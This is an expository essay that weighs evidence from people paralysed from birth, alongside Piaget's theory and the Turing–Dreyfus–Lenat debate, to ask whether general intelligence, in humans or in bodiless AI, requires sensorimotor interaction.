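# Does general intelligence require sensorimotor interaction? Evidence from people paralysed from birth

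## What the question asks, and what paralysis takes away

Congenital paralysis is the inability, from birth or the first months of life, to move most of the body or a given part of it. A child with such a condition may never crawl, pick up a toy or speak, but may still see, hear and feel what happens nearby. Psychologists and philosophers are interested in these children because a long line of theory holds that thinking grows out of acting on the world. If that is right, a child who cannot act should have trouble learning to think. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up the same cases because many of their programs have no body, and a person who became intelligent with very little use of one looks like evidence that such a program could do so too.

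How good that evidence is depends a great deal on what one takes the words to mean.

### The terms

General intelligence is the ability to learn and reason well across many different tasks. Psychologists measure it in people with batteries of tests whose scores correlate, so someone who does well on vocabulary also tends to do well on puzzles. The best-known battery, the Wechsler scales, requires a child to talk and handle objects, which rules out many paralysed children. Researchers often use Raven's matrices instead, where the child picks the missing piece of a pattern from six options. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, used Raven's for this reason, and they acknowledge that it contains only visual, nonverbal problems, while the Wechsler scales contain several kinds. A good Raven's score is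 direct evidence that a child can reason about patterns, but somewhat less direct evidence of general intelligence.

A concept is a mental representation that a person uses to sort things into a kind and draw conclusions about them. Someone with the concept of grasping can tell a grasp from a push and knows that a grasped object will move with the hand. Scientific reasoning means forming hypotheses about what causes what and checking them against evidence, which may come from observation alone or from intervention, which is setting a variable from outside to see what follows. A person could do well on pattern puzzles and still have a limited concept of lifting, or be poor at designing an experiment, so an ordinary test score is not enough to answer every question about paralysis and thought.

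Sensorimotor interaction is a loop in which an agent moves, perceives what its movement changed, and adjusts. An infant is in such a loop when it shakes a rattle, hears it and shakes harder, and also, less obviously, when it turns its eyes towards a voice and brings a face into view. Embodiment is having a body through which one perceives and acts, and theories of "embodied cognition" hold that thought depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* contrasts these theories with traditional cognitive science, which treated thinking separately from the mechanisms of sensing and movement. Grounding is a link between a symbol or concept and what it stands for, through perception, action or some other causal route.

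Writers use these words differently. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, so a program acting on files and websites counts as an agent without a body. They conclude that intelligence does not require embodiment. But they also argue that an agent can learn about cause and effect only by acting and receiving feedback, so their conclusion does not imply that intelligence can do without action. It also depends on their definition of intelligence as motivation, prediction, understanding of causality and learning from experience. That definition leaves out physical intuition, which they concede may well require a body.

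### Turing's two machines

The question is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report called *Intelligent Machinery*, which was not published in his lifetime, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, credits the report with the first distinction between embodied and disembodied machine intelligence. For the embodied kind, Turing imagined replacing a man part by part with cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", controlled remotely by a computer too large to carry. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical, and he noted that the machine would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He preferred to find out what a brain more or less without a body could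 do, and suggested games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. According to Brooks, games, translation and mathematics then made up a large part of AI's first decade.

Turing chose a machine without a body because of the limits of engineering in 1948, not because he had concluded that bodies were irrelevant. He trusted the embodied route more than the bodiless one.

Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) seemed less worried. He proposed to write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. The machine would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. But he wrote, "We need not be too concerned about the legs, eyes, etc." He argued that the case of Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, showed that education is possible as long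 as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

Keller could use her legs and hands, so her example bears on the need for sight and hearing, not for legs. The condition Turing attached may also matter more than it seems to. A pupil who can answer a teacher does something, perceives the teacher's response, and adjusts, which is a limited form of interaction. Turing did not think he had settled the matter. At the end of his paper, he proposes two possible starting points and recommends trying both: teaching a machine an abstract activity such as chess, or giving it the best sense organs that money can buy and teaching it English.

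Paralysis entered the debate through a dispute between a philosopher and a computer scientist. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would need bodies to be intelligent, and accused AI researchers of following a tradition, from Plato to Descartes, in which the body gets in the way of reason. Doug Lenat, who was building a vast database of common-sense facts called Cyc, replied by citing a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. "Madeleine", as the sociologist Harry Collins retells the case in *Interactional Imogen* (2020), was blind and severely disabled from birth and had become fully fluent through long conversations with her carers. Lenat argued that if she could do this, a computer without a human-like body could too.

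### Four claims under one name

Dreyfus and Lenat could talk past each other because "intelligence requires a body" covers at least four claims. A case like Madeleine's poses a problem for some of them but not others.

The *constitutive* claim is that action is part of what thinking is. Dreyfus (1992) gives the example of walking into a familiar kind of room. People can tell what deserves attention because they have a feel for rooms, developed "by crawling and walking around many rooms", and not because they consult a list of facts about floors and windows. For Dreyfus, their common sense about rooms consists in this skill. Psychologists have a narrower version, in which understanding the word "kick" partly consists in motor simulation, the covert use of one's own movement system. A person who has never performed an action but understands it as quickly and as fully as people who have would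 refute the constitutive claim. Weak muscles alone are not enough for this test, because a disease of the spinal cord leaves the brain's motor areas in place, and a child might in principle simulate movements that the limbs cannot carry out. But most such theories hold that simulations are built from past experience, so it is less clear what the child would build them from.

The *developmental* claim is that intelligence does not develop without action in childhood, whatever adult thought consists of. Its most famous defender is the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. An adult who breaks her neck and still thinks normally is not evidence against his view, because her intelligence developed before the injury. Someone who could not act on objects during the relevant years of childhood, but still reached ordinary intelligence, would refute the claim. A delay in such a child would be only weak evidence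 for it, because paralysed infants also spend more time in hospital and see only the places where someone carries them, which could also slow their development.

The *perceptual* claim is that a mind needs perception but can do without action. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, explain why studies of paralysis cannot test the part about perception. Most concepts draw on several senses at once, and a person born without arms has watched other people reach for things every day. Studies of such people therefore count against the idea that thinking about actions strictly requires intact motor simulation, but not against the broader idea that it requires some kind of simulation, perhaps visual. Refuting the broader idea would require a person with an ordinary concept of something that none of their senses could supply, which is why psychologists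 ask people born blind about colour. The part about action is easier to test. It is false if people who see and hear normally but cannot act show a lasting gap in their reasoning that neither brain injury nor missed schooling explains.

The fourth claim is that action is a *replaceable aid*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel takes this view of machines in *Post-Embodied AI*, calling embodiment "valuable but not necessary" for mind. Ostarek and Bottini describe a counterpart for people, in which simulation contributes to thought when it is available, but thought can proceed without it. This claim is the easiest of the four to believe but the hardest to test, because its defenders can read any delay as proof that action helps and any recovery as proof that something replaced it. To make the claim testable, they have to name the ability and the substitute for action in advance. Then a finding of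 no difference at all between people who acted and people who did not would count against action being an aid, and a deficit that no amount of watching, talking or directing others could repair would count against it being replaceable.

### The argument from congenital paralysis

With the claims apart, the argument that Lenat had in mind can be put in steps.

1. Some people are unable from birth to act on objects.
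2. Some of these people reach ordinary general intelligence.
3. If acting on objects were necessary for general intelligence, none of them would.
4. So acting on objects is not necessary for general intelligence in people.
5. What human intelligence can do without, machine intelligence can do without as well.
6. So a machine could be generally intelligent without acting on objects.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to reject a premise. It mainly challenges the developmental claim, whose defenders usually dispute premise 1. They point out that nearly every child can move some part of the body, and argue that a small movement, repeated for its effect, may be enough for development.

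Premise 2 depends on measurement. Critics can ask whether the tests were broad enough, whether people with ordinary overall scores are weak in a particular area, such as spatial concepts or the design of experiments, and which patients lived long enough to be tested. When von Gontard and colleagues studied intelligence in spinal muscular atrophy in 2002, 128 of the 261 patients in their original sample had died, according to the systematic review *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*. Most of those who died had the most severe form in the study.

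Premise 3 is true by definition if "necessary" is read strictly. But a developmental theorist may have meant only that children normally develop general intelligence through action, and that watching and talking can take its place when action is blocked. This defence works, but it replaces the developmental claim with the weaker claim that action is a replaceable aid, and people who use the defence do not always notice that concession.

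The dispute about machines is over premise 5. Collins once sided with Lenat, but he now thinks Lenat's argument was too simple because Madeleine, whatever her own body could do, had inherited a brain that evolved in a species that walked, used tools and talked. A computer has no such inheritance. She also had what Collins calls a generalised body, with a sense of up and down, of gravity and of movement. He complains, fairly, that those who think such a body is essential have never specified how much of it could be removed before intelligence became impossible.

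Collins also argues that someone can understand a practice by talking with the people who engage in it, without ever engaging in it themselves, as the manager of a large physics project does every day. But a group who only ever talked could not have developed the language of the practice, because there would have been nothing for it to describe. This limits even the conclusion about people, since somebody may have to act on objects even if no particular individual does.

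### What each condition removes and leaves

Most of the human evidence comes from people with four kinds of condition. Children with limb deficiency are born without all or part of one or more limbs. Cerebral palsy is a lasting movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain or by its abnormal growth. Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is a genetic loss of the motor neurons in the spinal cord. Type 1 begins before 6 months, and untreated children never sit. Type 2 begins between 6 and 18 months, and untreated children never walk. Moebius syndrome paralyses the face from birth and usually stops the eyes from turning outwards.

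| | Limb deficiency | Severe cerebral palsy | SMA type 1, untreated | SMA type 2, untreated | Moebius syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sight** | Intact | Often impaired | Intact | Intact | Usually intact |
| **Hearing** | Intact | Sometimes impaired | Intact | Intact | Usually intact |
| **Touch** | Intact apart from the missing limb | Sometimes impaired | Intact | Intact | Usually intact |
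| **Gaze** | Intact | Sometimes hard to control | Usable, often the main signal | Intact | Sideways movement limited |
| **Voice** | Intact | Slurred to absent | Guttural sounds to nasal speech | Present, sometimes weak | Present; lip sounds difficult |
| **Grasp** | Absent or reduced; feet may take over | Poor to absent | Very weak or absent | Weak, after months of reaching | Usually intact; some hands malformed |
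| **Locomotion** | Intact if the legs are | Very limited or absent | Absent | Sits; never walks | Usually intact, often late |
| **Brain injury** | None | Yes, or abnormal development | No injury as such; shortage of SMN protein may affect the brain | As in type 1 | Brainstem affected; the rest usually spared |

No condition is an ideal test. Limb deficiency does not affect the brain, but it leaves many ways to act, and a child without arms may become very skilled with her feet. Severe cerebral palsy can prevent nearly all useful movement, but the brain is usually damaged too, so a low test score is weak evidence that the lack of movement limited intelligence. A high score is much more informative, because the child achieved it despite both impairments. Moebius syndrome is mainly relevant to narrower theories about the face, such as the theory that people need to mimic an expression to recognise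 it.

SMA comes closest to severe paralysis without brain injury, but it may affect more than the spinal cord, because all cells, including those of the developing brain, use the SMN protein that patients lack. The label "SMA type 1" also covers both children who can barely move and children who can do a fair amount. Zappa and colleagues divide type 1 by age of onset and head control. In type 1a the signs appear at birth or within weeks, in type 1b they appear by three months, and neither group ever gains head control. Children with type 1c fall ill between three and six months and do gain it. Of the 22 children in their study, only two had type 1a and twelve had type 1c. On a 64-point motor scale, the median score was 13 for types 1a and 1b together and 32 for type 1c.

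Type 2 is an even weaker test of what early action contributes. Babies usually begin to reach for things at around four or five months. A child whose disease starts at ten months has already had about half a year of grabbing, banging and dropping things, so her later intelligence can show whether a mind develops without walking, but not whether it develops without those earlier actions.

At the other extreme is type 0, which begins before birth. *Cognitive Impairment in Adult Patients with 5q-Associated Spinal Muscular Atrophy* records that it restricts movement even in the womb. These infants would be the most informative cases, but they very rarely live long enough to be tested.

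Researchers have almost never observed total loss of all action from birth, partly because survival is short and partly because a child who could move nothing, not even her eyes, could not answer a question. Zappa and colleagues accepted any unmistakable sign for "yes" and "no", including a movement of the eyebrows, but they could include only children who could make one. A child who can signal "yes" can also do so outside the clinic, to get a parent to turn the page or bring a toy closer.

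## Piaget's claim that thought begins in action

Whether a mind can develop through actions as small as raising an eyebrow to get a parent to turn a page depends on what action contributes. Jean Piaget gave the most detailed answer, based largely on watching his own three children, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent, in their cribs and sometimes intervening to see what they would do. He and his wife made all the observations, without a second observer to check them. Ginsburg and Opper (2016), in *Infancy*, defend the method because a parent can tell whether a baby failed to wind up a toy or just lost interest, and because other researchers have generally replicated his observations.

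Piaget called the first two years of life the sensorimotor stage. He thought that infants in this stage deal with the world by perceiving and moving, and cannot yet think about what is absent. He divided the stage into six steps and insisted on their order but not on the exact ages at which infants reach them.

### From reflex to thought

In the first month, infants act by reflex, but their reflexes change with use. On his second day, Laurent sucked between meals with nothing in his mouth. At twenty days, hungry and put to the wrong part of the breast, he let go of the skin and moved his mouth until he found the nipple. Piaget saw two processes here. In assimilation, the infant applies a pattern of action he already has, which Piaget called a scheme, to something new, as when he sucks a blanket. In accommodation, he changes the scheme to fit the new object.

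From about one to four months, the infant repeats actions on his own body. Piaget called these primary circular reactions, "circular" because the result of the action prompts the infant to do it again. Laurent's hand fell against his mouth by chance and slipped away, and he tried to get it back. At first he chased the hand with his mouth, but a little later he brought the hand to his mouth thirteen times in a row.

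Secondary circular reactions, which Piaget placed between about four and ten months, have their effect outside the body. In his best example, from before Laurent was even three months old, Piaget ran a string from the baby's right hand to some celluloid balls, with rattles inside, that hung over the crib. Laurent moved, the balls rattled, and he moved more. Because the noise might just have excited Laurent and made him thrash about, shaking the balls again, Piaget accepted that he was shaking them on purpose only when his right arm swung regularly while the left hardly moved, and when he blinked before the rattle sounded. When Piaget later tied the string to the left arm, that arm soon did the swinging. Piaget still did not call this intelligence, because Laurent had found his goal by accident and then only repeated himself.

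In the fourth step, towards the end of the first year, the infant starts with a goal and uses a familiar action to reach it, such as lifting a cloth to get a toy. The fifth step brings tertiary circular reactions, in which the child varies an action to see how the result changes. In one example from the notes *Sensori-motor Intelligence*, a toy lies out of reach on a rug. The child grabs a corner of the rug, sees that the toy moves with it, and gradually works out how to pull the toy in.

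The theory's main purpose is to explain the last step, at around eighteen months. A child wants a thimble from a matchbox that is open only a crack. He fumbles with it and fails, then stops, looks, slowly opens and closes his mouth, and slips a finger into the crack to widen it. Piaget took the mouth movement to represent the widening. On this account, a mental representation is an action abbreviated until the child can perform it without moving. Ginsburg and Opper describe a much earlier example of abbreviation. At six months, Lucienne saw two toy parrots, which she had sometimes had in her crib, hanging from a chandelier. She gave a brief kick but did not try to swing them. Ginsburg and Opper call this kind of abbreviated action "the first approximation to thought".

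Object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, develops alongside these steps. In *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, Piaget (1955) set out to explain how infants use sensorimotor intelligence to construct a world of objects, space and causes. A newborn who loses sight of a face turns to something else. An infant of two or three months keeps staring at the place where the face vanished, but Piaget dismissed this as a continuation of the earlier looking. At five to seven months, a baby who is about to seize a toy will withdraw his hand if someone covers the toy. For Piaget, an object's permanence "begins with the action of looking for it", and even then a child may go back to where he last found it. Children are supposed to learn permanence by handling things. When a child turns a toy over, drops it and brings it close to his face, he encounters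 the same toy through different actions, and so comes to treat it as separate from any one of them.

### Hands, or any activity at all

Readers have interpreted Piaget's claim in two ways. The strong reading is that infants must handle objects, with hands or something very like them. The weak reading is that any coordinated activity is enough, as long as the infant can repeat it for its effect.

Both readings have some support in Piaget's account. Ginsburg and Opper write that infants recognise a partly hidden object only after they have become skilled at manipulating things, which favours the strong reading. But a scheme is whatever stays the same each time someone repeats an action, and the action need not involve the fingers. Lucienne's kick, for example, was the remnant of a scheme she had carried out with her legs. The weak reading therefore fits the theory better, though the strong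 one is easier to test and is probably what most critics have had in mind.

Neither reading follows from the observations. Saying that a baby doesn't search for a toy because he is at the third step only restates that he doesn't search. Piaget's explanation is that acting at one step produces the next, but he couldn't test this with his three children because they all had working hands. Their understanding might have matured at the same time as their hands without depending on them.

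### Children born without limbs

Thalidomide, which doctors gave as a sedative in the late 1950s and early 1960s, created a terrible natural experiment when thousands of women who took it early in pregnancy had babies with short or missing limbs. The Montreal psychologist Thérèse Gouin Decarie writes in her *Curriculum Vitae* that in 1963 the city's rehabilitation institute asked her to assess the mental and emotional development of 33 of these children. She did not oppose Piaget, who had written the preface to her book on intelligence and emotion in young children. The project ran for years, and her students' theses included studies of a child with malformations of all four limbs and of a group of six- and seven-year-olds who had trouble with drawing and writing.

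Psychologists who doubt Piaget usually cite Gouin Decarie's work as evidence that children with badly malformed arms still come to understand that hidden objects exist. This is weaker evidence against the strong reading than it may seem. According to thalidomide.ca's *Congenital Malformations*, the most common malformation linked to the drug is phocomelia, in which the limb is stunted. A child with phocomelia often has a hand or a few fingers close to the shoulder, and can push or pinch things with them. Thalidomide also left some people with neurodevelopmental problems, so a low test score may not be due to a lack of experience handling objects. A baby who spends months in hospital for operations and fittings is deprived of her mother as well as the use of her hands. Gouin Decarie raised this difficulty in the title of a 1977 article, *Carence sensori-motrice ou carence maternelle?* ("Sensorimotor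 deprivation or maternal deprivation?").

*Congenital Anomalies of the Limbs* (1964), the same institute's review of its older cases, describes psychological assessments of 41 patients, 21 male and 20 female, and reports no relation between intelligence and disability. Comparing these patients with each other has an advantage over asking whether limbless children score normally, because all of them had grown up with unusual limbs and the treatment that goes with them. If handling things drives intelligence, those with the least use of their limbs should have done worst. But with only 41 patients, the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.3, which would matter a good deal in practice. Mano, Fujiwara and colleagues (2023), in *Intellectual Characteristics in Children With Congenital Unilateral Upper Limb Deficiencies*, gave a Wechsler test to ten children aged four to six who lacked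 a hand or part of a forearm on one side, and found nothing unusual about their cognitive level. This is even weaker evidence on the question, because each child had another hand, and even the strong reading does not say that an infant needs two.

The best single case is a boy born without limbs, described in *Cognitive development in the absence of object manipulation during infancy* (Kopp and Shaperman, 1973). Until he was two and a half, he interacted with his surroundings by looking, listening, and batting and rolling objects with his head and trunk. He then received an artificial arm attached at the shoulder. Between the ages of 2.9 and 3.4, the researchers gave him the Stanford-Binet, a standard intelligence test, and a scale of sensorimotor abilities, and recorded his spontaneous speech. On most measures he was at or near the level for his age.

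He had already owned the prosthetic arm for some months when he was tested, and "most measures" means he may have been weak on some. Still, he had gone through the whole of Piaget's sensorimotor stage without grasping anything, and a few months with a prosthesis could hardly have made up for two and a half years of missed development. One such child is enough to refute the claim that every child needs hands. His case does not refute the weak reading, though, because a child who bats a ball with his head, watches it roll and bats it again is performing a secondary circular reaction. Testing the weak reading requires a child who cannot bat anything with any part of the body.

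### The dispute about eye movements

In 1972, Jordan presented Piaget's followers with the case of a person who had been severely paralysed from birth but whose mind had still developed. Piaget's theory holds that cognition grows out of circular reactions, so the case would count against it if the person could not perform them. The reply in Piaget's defence was that the person could still move their eyes, and that eye movements are secondary circular reactions and would be enough. Segalowitz (1980) rejected this reply in *Piaget's Achilles' Heel*, arguing that moving the eyes does not count as a secondary circular reaction and therefore can't explain how the person's mind developed.

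At first sight, Piaget's definition supports Segalowitz. A secondary circular reaction is an action that the infant repeats because of its effect on the surroundings. When a baby looks from the lamp to the door, what she sees changes, but the lamp and the door stay as they were. This is a sensorimotor loop, but her action changes only her own view of the room. That puts looking in the same class as thumb-sucking. Piaget's refusal to count a fixed stare as a search also supports this reading.

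A baby might learn more from this loop than the label "primary" suggests. She can test whether things persist when nobody sees them by looking away from the lamp and back, which she can do hundreds of times a day, and the lamp is there each time. She can also learn to tell her own movements from the world's, because the whole scene shifts when she turns her eyes, but only the cat shifts when it walks off. She cannot learn by looking how heavy the lamp is, or what would happen if she pulled the cloth it stands on.

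However, a baby is usually with other people, who, unlike a lamp, can respond to her look. Suppose that a paralysed infant looks hard at a toy and her father brings it over. Her look has now changed something in the room. Piaget could not easily object that the father moved the toy, because the infants he describes do not care how an effect comes about. *Sensori-motor Intelligence* describes how a baby who has learned to shake rattles by pulling a cord will go on pulling it to try to influence objects two yards away. Piaget regarded this half-magical idea of causation as normal at that age. If pulling a cord that isn't connected to those objects can belong to a circular reaction, it is hard to see why a glance that works through a father could not.

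Infants can discover that their gaze has effects. Medical Xpress' *Infant eye movement and cognition* (2012) describes a Frankfurt study in which an eye tracker let babies of six and eight months control what appeared on a screen. The babies quickly learned to look at the spot that brought up a new picture, and were anticipating the picture after as few as three trials. But the computer responded immediately and every time, whereas a father may be in the kitchen when his baby looks at a toy, or may bring the wrong one. According to Ginsburg and Opper, Piaget held that an infant who does not perceive the connection between act and result can learn nothing further from it, so infants may learn very little from a slow or erratic response.

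Segalowitz therefore seems right about eye movements by themselves, but not necessarily about eye movements that somebody reliably responds to. We can't tell which kind the child had from a description of her paralysis. We would need to know whether her household reliably responded to her eye movements in her first year.

By Piaget's fifth step, a child no longer pulls a rug to get a toy lying beside it, because he understands that the rug must touch the toy to move it. A child who can move things only through other people gets no practice at this, even with an attentive father, because he fetches the toy wherever it lies. If children learn this by acting for themselves, she should be slow to learn it, unless she can learn it by watching.

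### Can the weak reading be refuted?

Counting so much as action risks making Piaget's claim impossible to disprove. Anyone who can take a test can give some signal, and a defender of Piaget can always say that thought developed through this signal or the gaze that came before it.

*Information Prosthetics for the Handicapped* (Papert and Weir, 1978) describes a young man called Jay, whose cerebral palsy was so severe that he could not handle objects in any controlled way. His body did not respond consistently even to his own intentions, so he could not reliably repeat an action for its effect. Seymour Papert had worked with Piaget in Geneva before moving to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he and his colleagues developed Logo, a programming language for children. He and Weir taught Jay the beginnings of Turtle Geometry, in which the learner writes commands that steer a drawing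 point around a screen. Several hundred other people had taken the same lessons, and by comparison Jay's rate of learning gave no sign of weak spatial thinking. In some respects he was unusually quick. Papert and Weir guessed that because he could do so little with physical objects, he had become better than most people at working in his head.

They wrote that only a "simple-minded" interpretation would suggest that Jay refuted Piaget, though his intelligence did force a redefinition of many of Piaget's concepts. They also described their data as very limited and impressionistic, which is reasonable caution. But the redefinition is a bigger problem for Piaget than they suggested, because a theory that redefines action to fit each awkward case ends up predicting nothing about paralysed children.

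The weak reading can be tested only if its defenders say beforehand what minimum of action it requires. They might settle on acts that reliably change something outside the body, whether directly or through another person. Someone who had none of these for two years and later reasoned normally would refute the theory. Such a person may be impossible to find, so a comparison would be more practical. Researchers could give one group of severely paralysed infants an eye tracker that lets them set toys moving, and show a second group the same toys moving just as often but outside their control. If Piaget is right even in the weak sense, the first group's thinking should develop faster. If the study included enough infants and still found no difference, it would be hard to argue that action had contributed to their development.

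Papert and Weir proposed something less drastic. In children without disabilities, certain abilities tend to develop together, such as putting things in order of size and understanding that an amount stays the same when its shape changes. Papert and Weir planned to use objects on a screen to test whether these abilities also developed together in eight children with cerebral palsy, and how late they appeared. An uneven profile would be only suggestive, because infants without disabilities are often at different sensorimotor steps on different tasks.

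Bebko and colleagues reconsidered Piaget's theory for children with physical disabilities in 1992 and concluded that there are alternative pathways through sensorimotor development. This conclusion fits the limbless boy well and Jay reasonably well, but it comes close to the claim that action is a replaceable aid. How much of Piaget's claim survives depends on whether watching is one of these pathways. If a child can learn what she needs by seeing other people lift cloths and pull rugs, she does not have to act at all, even in the weak sense.

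### What infants understand before they can search

The other challenge to Piaget came from studies of infants without disabilities. He inferred what infants understood largely from what they did with their hands, but a baby may fail to lift a cloth off a hidden object because the movement is difficult. From the 1980s, psychologists instead measured how long infants looked at things, on the theory that infants look longer at what surprises them.

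Slater and Quinn (2012), in *Developmental Psychology*, count Renée Baillargeon's "drawbridge" experiment among the classic studies of the field. Baillargeon let infants get used to a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, then put a box in its path. In one event the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the other it swung all the way over, as though the box were not there. Infants of about four and a half months looked longer at the second event, which suggested that they knew the hidden box was still there. They had barely begun to reach for things, and on Piaget's timetable they would not search for a covered toy until several months later.

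Rivera, Wakeley and Langer reported in 1999 that infants of five and a half months looked longer at the drawbridge's full swing whether or not anything stood in its way, perhaps because babies just like to watch more movement. Baillargeon replied that infants had passed many other tests with quite different designs. In one, a toy car rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side, although a box had been sitting on its track. The variety of these tests is good evidence that Piaget put the beginnings of object permanence too late, even if the drawbridge test alone is not. How much too late is still unsettled.

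An early date for the idea of objects counts against the strong reading far more than the weak one. A baby who has hardly grasped anything cannot have got the idea by grasping, but she has had months of practice using her eyes. In *A lesson from robotics*, Schlesinger argues that models of infant development often need to simulate an agent with a body, and he uses a model of eye movements to reproduce what infants do when they watch the car. On this approach, a long look is itself an action, so looking-time studies do not test a passive mind.

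Imitation looked for a while like an even worse problem for Piaget. He and others had held that infants cannot copy facial gestures until they are about eight to twelve months old. Meltzoff and Moore (1977), in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, reported that babies of 12 to 21 days could do it, and inferred that newborns can match movements they see to movements of their own that they cannot see. Such an inborn link could help a paralysed child understand other people's actions without first performing them herself. But Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly over their first nine weeks, and reported in 2016 that the babies were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing a different one. Meltzoff and others disputed the methods and the analysis. While that dispute remains unresolved, newborn imitation is not a reliable explanation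 of how a paralysed child comes to understand people who can move.

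## Severe cerebral palsy, and how to test people who cannot point or speak

The boy without limbs could bat a ball with his head and watch it roll. A child with severe cerebral palsy may find that harder even with all four limbs, because her muscles stiffen or jerk when she tries to move, and the same attempt can produce a different movement each time. If minds develop by repeating actions for their effects, she has had less opportunity to do this than he had. Cerebral palsy also affects about two in every thousand children, so there are many more people to test than there are among those born without limbs.

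The brain injury that causes a child's cerebral palsy may itself lower her score, and the worst injuries tend to go with the least movement. Ballester-Plané, Laporta-Hoyos and colleagues (*Cognitive functioning in dyskinetic cerebral palsy*) tested 52 people in Barcelona with the dyskinetic form, which causes involuntary movements. Two of the 15 who walked unaided and 15 of the 23 who could not walk had damage to the brain's white matter, the wiring that connects its regions. Three of the walkers and 14 of the non-walkers had a history of epilepsy. So although the non-walkers scored lower on nearly every test, there was no way to tell how much of the gap came from not moving.

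A high score is easier to interpret than a low one, because the child reached an ordinary level despite the paralysis, whether or not the brain injury lowered her score.

### One success and many failures

One person who became intelligent without acting on objects would refute the claim that such action is necessary. A group's average score is less conclusive. Suppose that severely paralysed children score, on average, 30 points below other children on an IQ test, where the population average is 100. We would expect this gap if action were necessary, but also if action were merely helpful, or if it made no difference and the brain injury caused the whole gap.

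One success is strong evidence only if it is well documented. Someone needs to have recorded how little the child could do in her first two years, since a child who lost the use of her hands at three doesn't count. Her answers have to be her own, and the test has to measure the ability in dispute. Ostarek and Bottini point out that normal performance by people who lack some experience shows only that the experience is unnecessary for the task they performed, which may be much narrower than intelligence.

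Successful cases are not hard to find under less strict criteria. In *Recognizing Talent*, Willard-Holt (1994) studied two students with cerebral palsy, chosen for their high potential. But gifted students are usually studied years after infancy, when it is much easier to establish how they think than what they could do with their hands at eight months.

### Hidden objects and later reasoning

Between 1974 and 1976, a researcher at New York University Medical Center tested object permanence in 34 children, aged nine months to twelve years, who had been quadriplegic from birth. Sixteen showed high levels of object permanence, which Piaget took as a sign that a child can represent what is absent. The severity of the children's paralysis explained less than 15% of the variation in their scores. Among children with equally severe disabilities, mental age explained 25%.

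The sixteen successes matter most because they show that a child with severe paralysis of all four limbs can reach this milestone. The percentages are less decisive. A variable that explains 15% of the variation in scores has a correlation of nearly 0.4 with them, which is not trivial. All the children were also severely handicapped, so the study could not compare them with children who moved freely. Mental age is a problematic rival explanation, because a child who understands that hidden things still exist will probably also do better on a test of mental age.

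The wide age range causes another problem. Children without disabilities normally understand hidden objects by about age two, so a ten-year-old who succeeds may have learned to do so eight years late. *Sensorimotor development in cerebral-palsied infants assessed with the Uzgiris-Hunt scales* covers 89 infants aged six months to two years, when a delay would show. Most were delayed on most of the scales, and those with all four limbs affected did significantly worse than those with milder forms. The two results are compatible. Severely affected infants may be late to understand hidden objects, whether because of the injury or the lack of practice, and many may eventually understand them. That would fit both the view that action is a replaceable aid and the view that brain injury slows everything down.

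Object permanence is only the end of Piaget's first stage, the sensorimotor stage. He thought later logical reasoning, which he called operational thought, was built on this stage. For example, a child capable of operational thought knows that pouring water into a thinner glass doesn't change the amount. Virginia Berninger argued in 1988 that operational thought can develop without a normal sensorimotor stage. This challenges Piaget more seriously than success with hidden objects does, because it concerns the reasoning that the sensorimotor stage was supposed to make possible. But Piaget's defenders could again reply that a sensorimotor stage carried out with the eyes or through other people, though not normal, was enough.

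### How many score in the normal range

*Executive function and general intellectual functioning in dyskinetic cerebral palsy* (Laporta-Hoyos, Ballester-Plané and colleagues, 2019) compiles earlier results for the dyskinetic form and the more common spastic form, in which the muscles are stiff. Studies led by Strauss, Himmelmann and Dalvand report the share of people with an IQ of at least about 70, the usual cut-off for intellectual disability.

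| Study | Dyskinetic | Spastic, all four limbs | How they measured intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strauss, 2005** | 20% of 20 people | 2% of 426 | Not specified; reliability untested |
| **Himmelmann, 2006** | 40% of 50 | None of 20 | Tests, or an estimate from clinical observation |
| **Dalvand, 2012** | 35% of 53 | 13% of 218 | Wechsler tests |

Strauss's figures are the most relevant here because nobody in that sample had useful hand movement or could crawl, creep, scoot or walk. About 13 of the 446 had an IQ of 70 or more. That is a very small share, but if the scores are right, it is still a lot of counterexamples to the claim that general intelligence requires sensorimotor interaction. However, Strauss and colleagues warned that they had not tested the reliability of the assessments, and in a sample of 446, a few wrong entries could produce a handful of high scorers. One child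 whose answers can be checked is therefore better evidence than the top 3% of a large survey. An IQ of 70 is also still 30 points below the average, although it rules out intellectual disability as usually defined.

A Norwegian study by Stadskleiv and colleagues (2018) adapted its tests so that severely impaired children could answer by looking. Six of its eight children with dyskinetic cerebral palsy scored 85 or more, as did three of the nine with spastic cerebral palsy in all four limbs. In Dalvand's study, which used Wechsler tests, the corresponding shares were 26% and 8%. The groups differed in other ways, and the Norwegian ones were tiny, but a gap this large suggests that the choice of test may matter.

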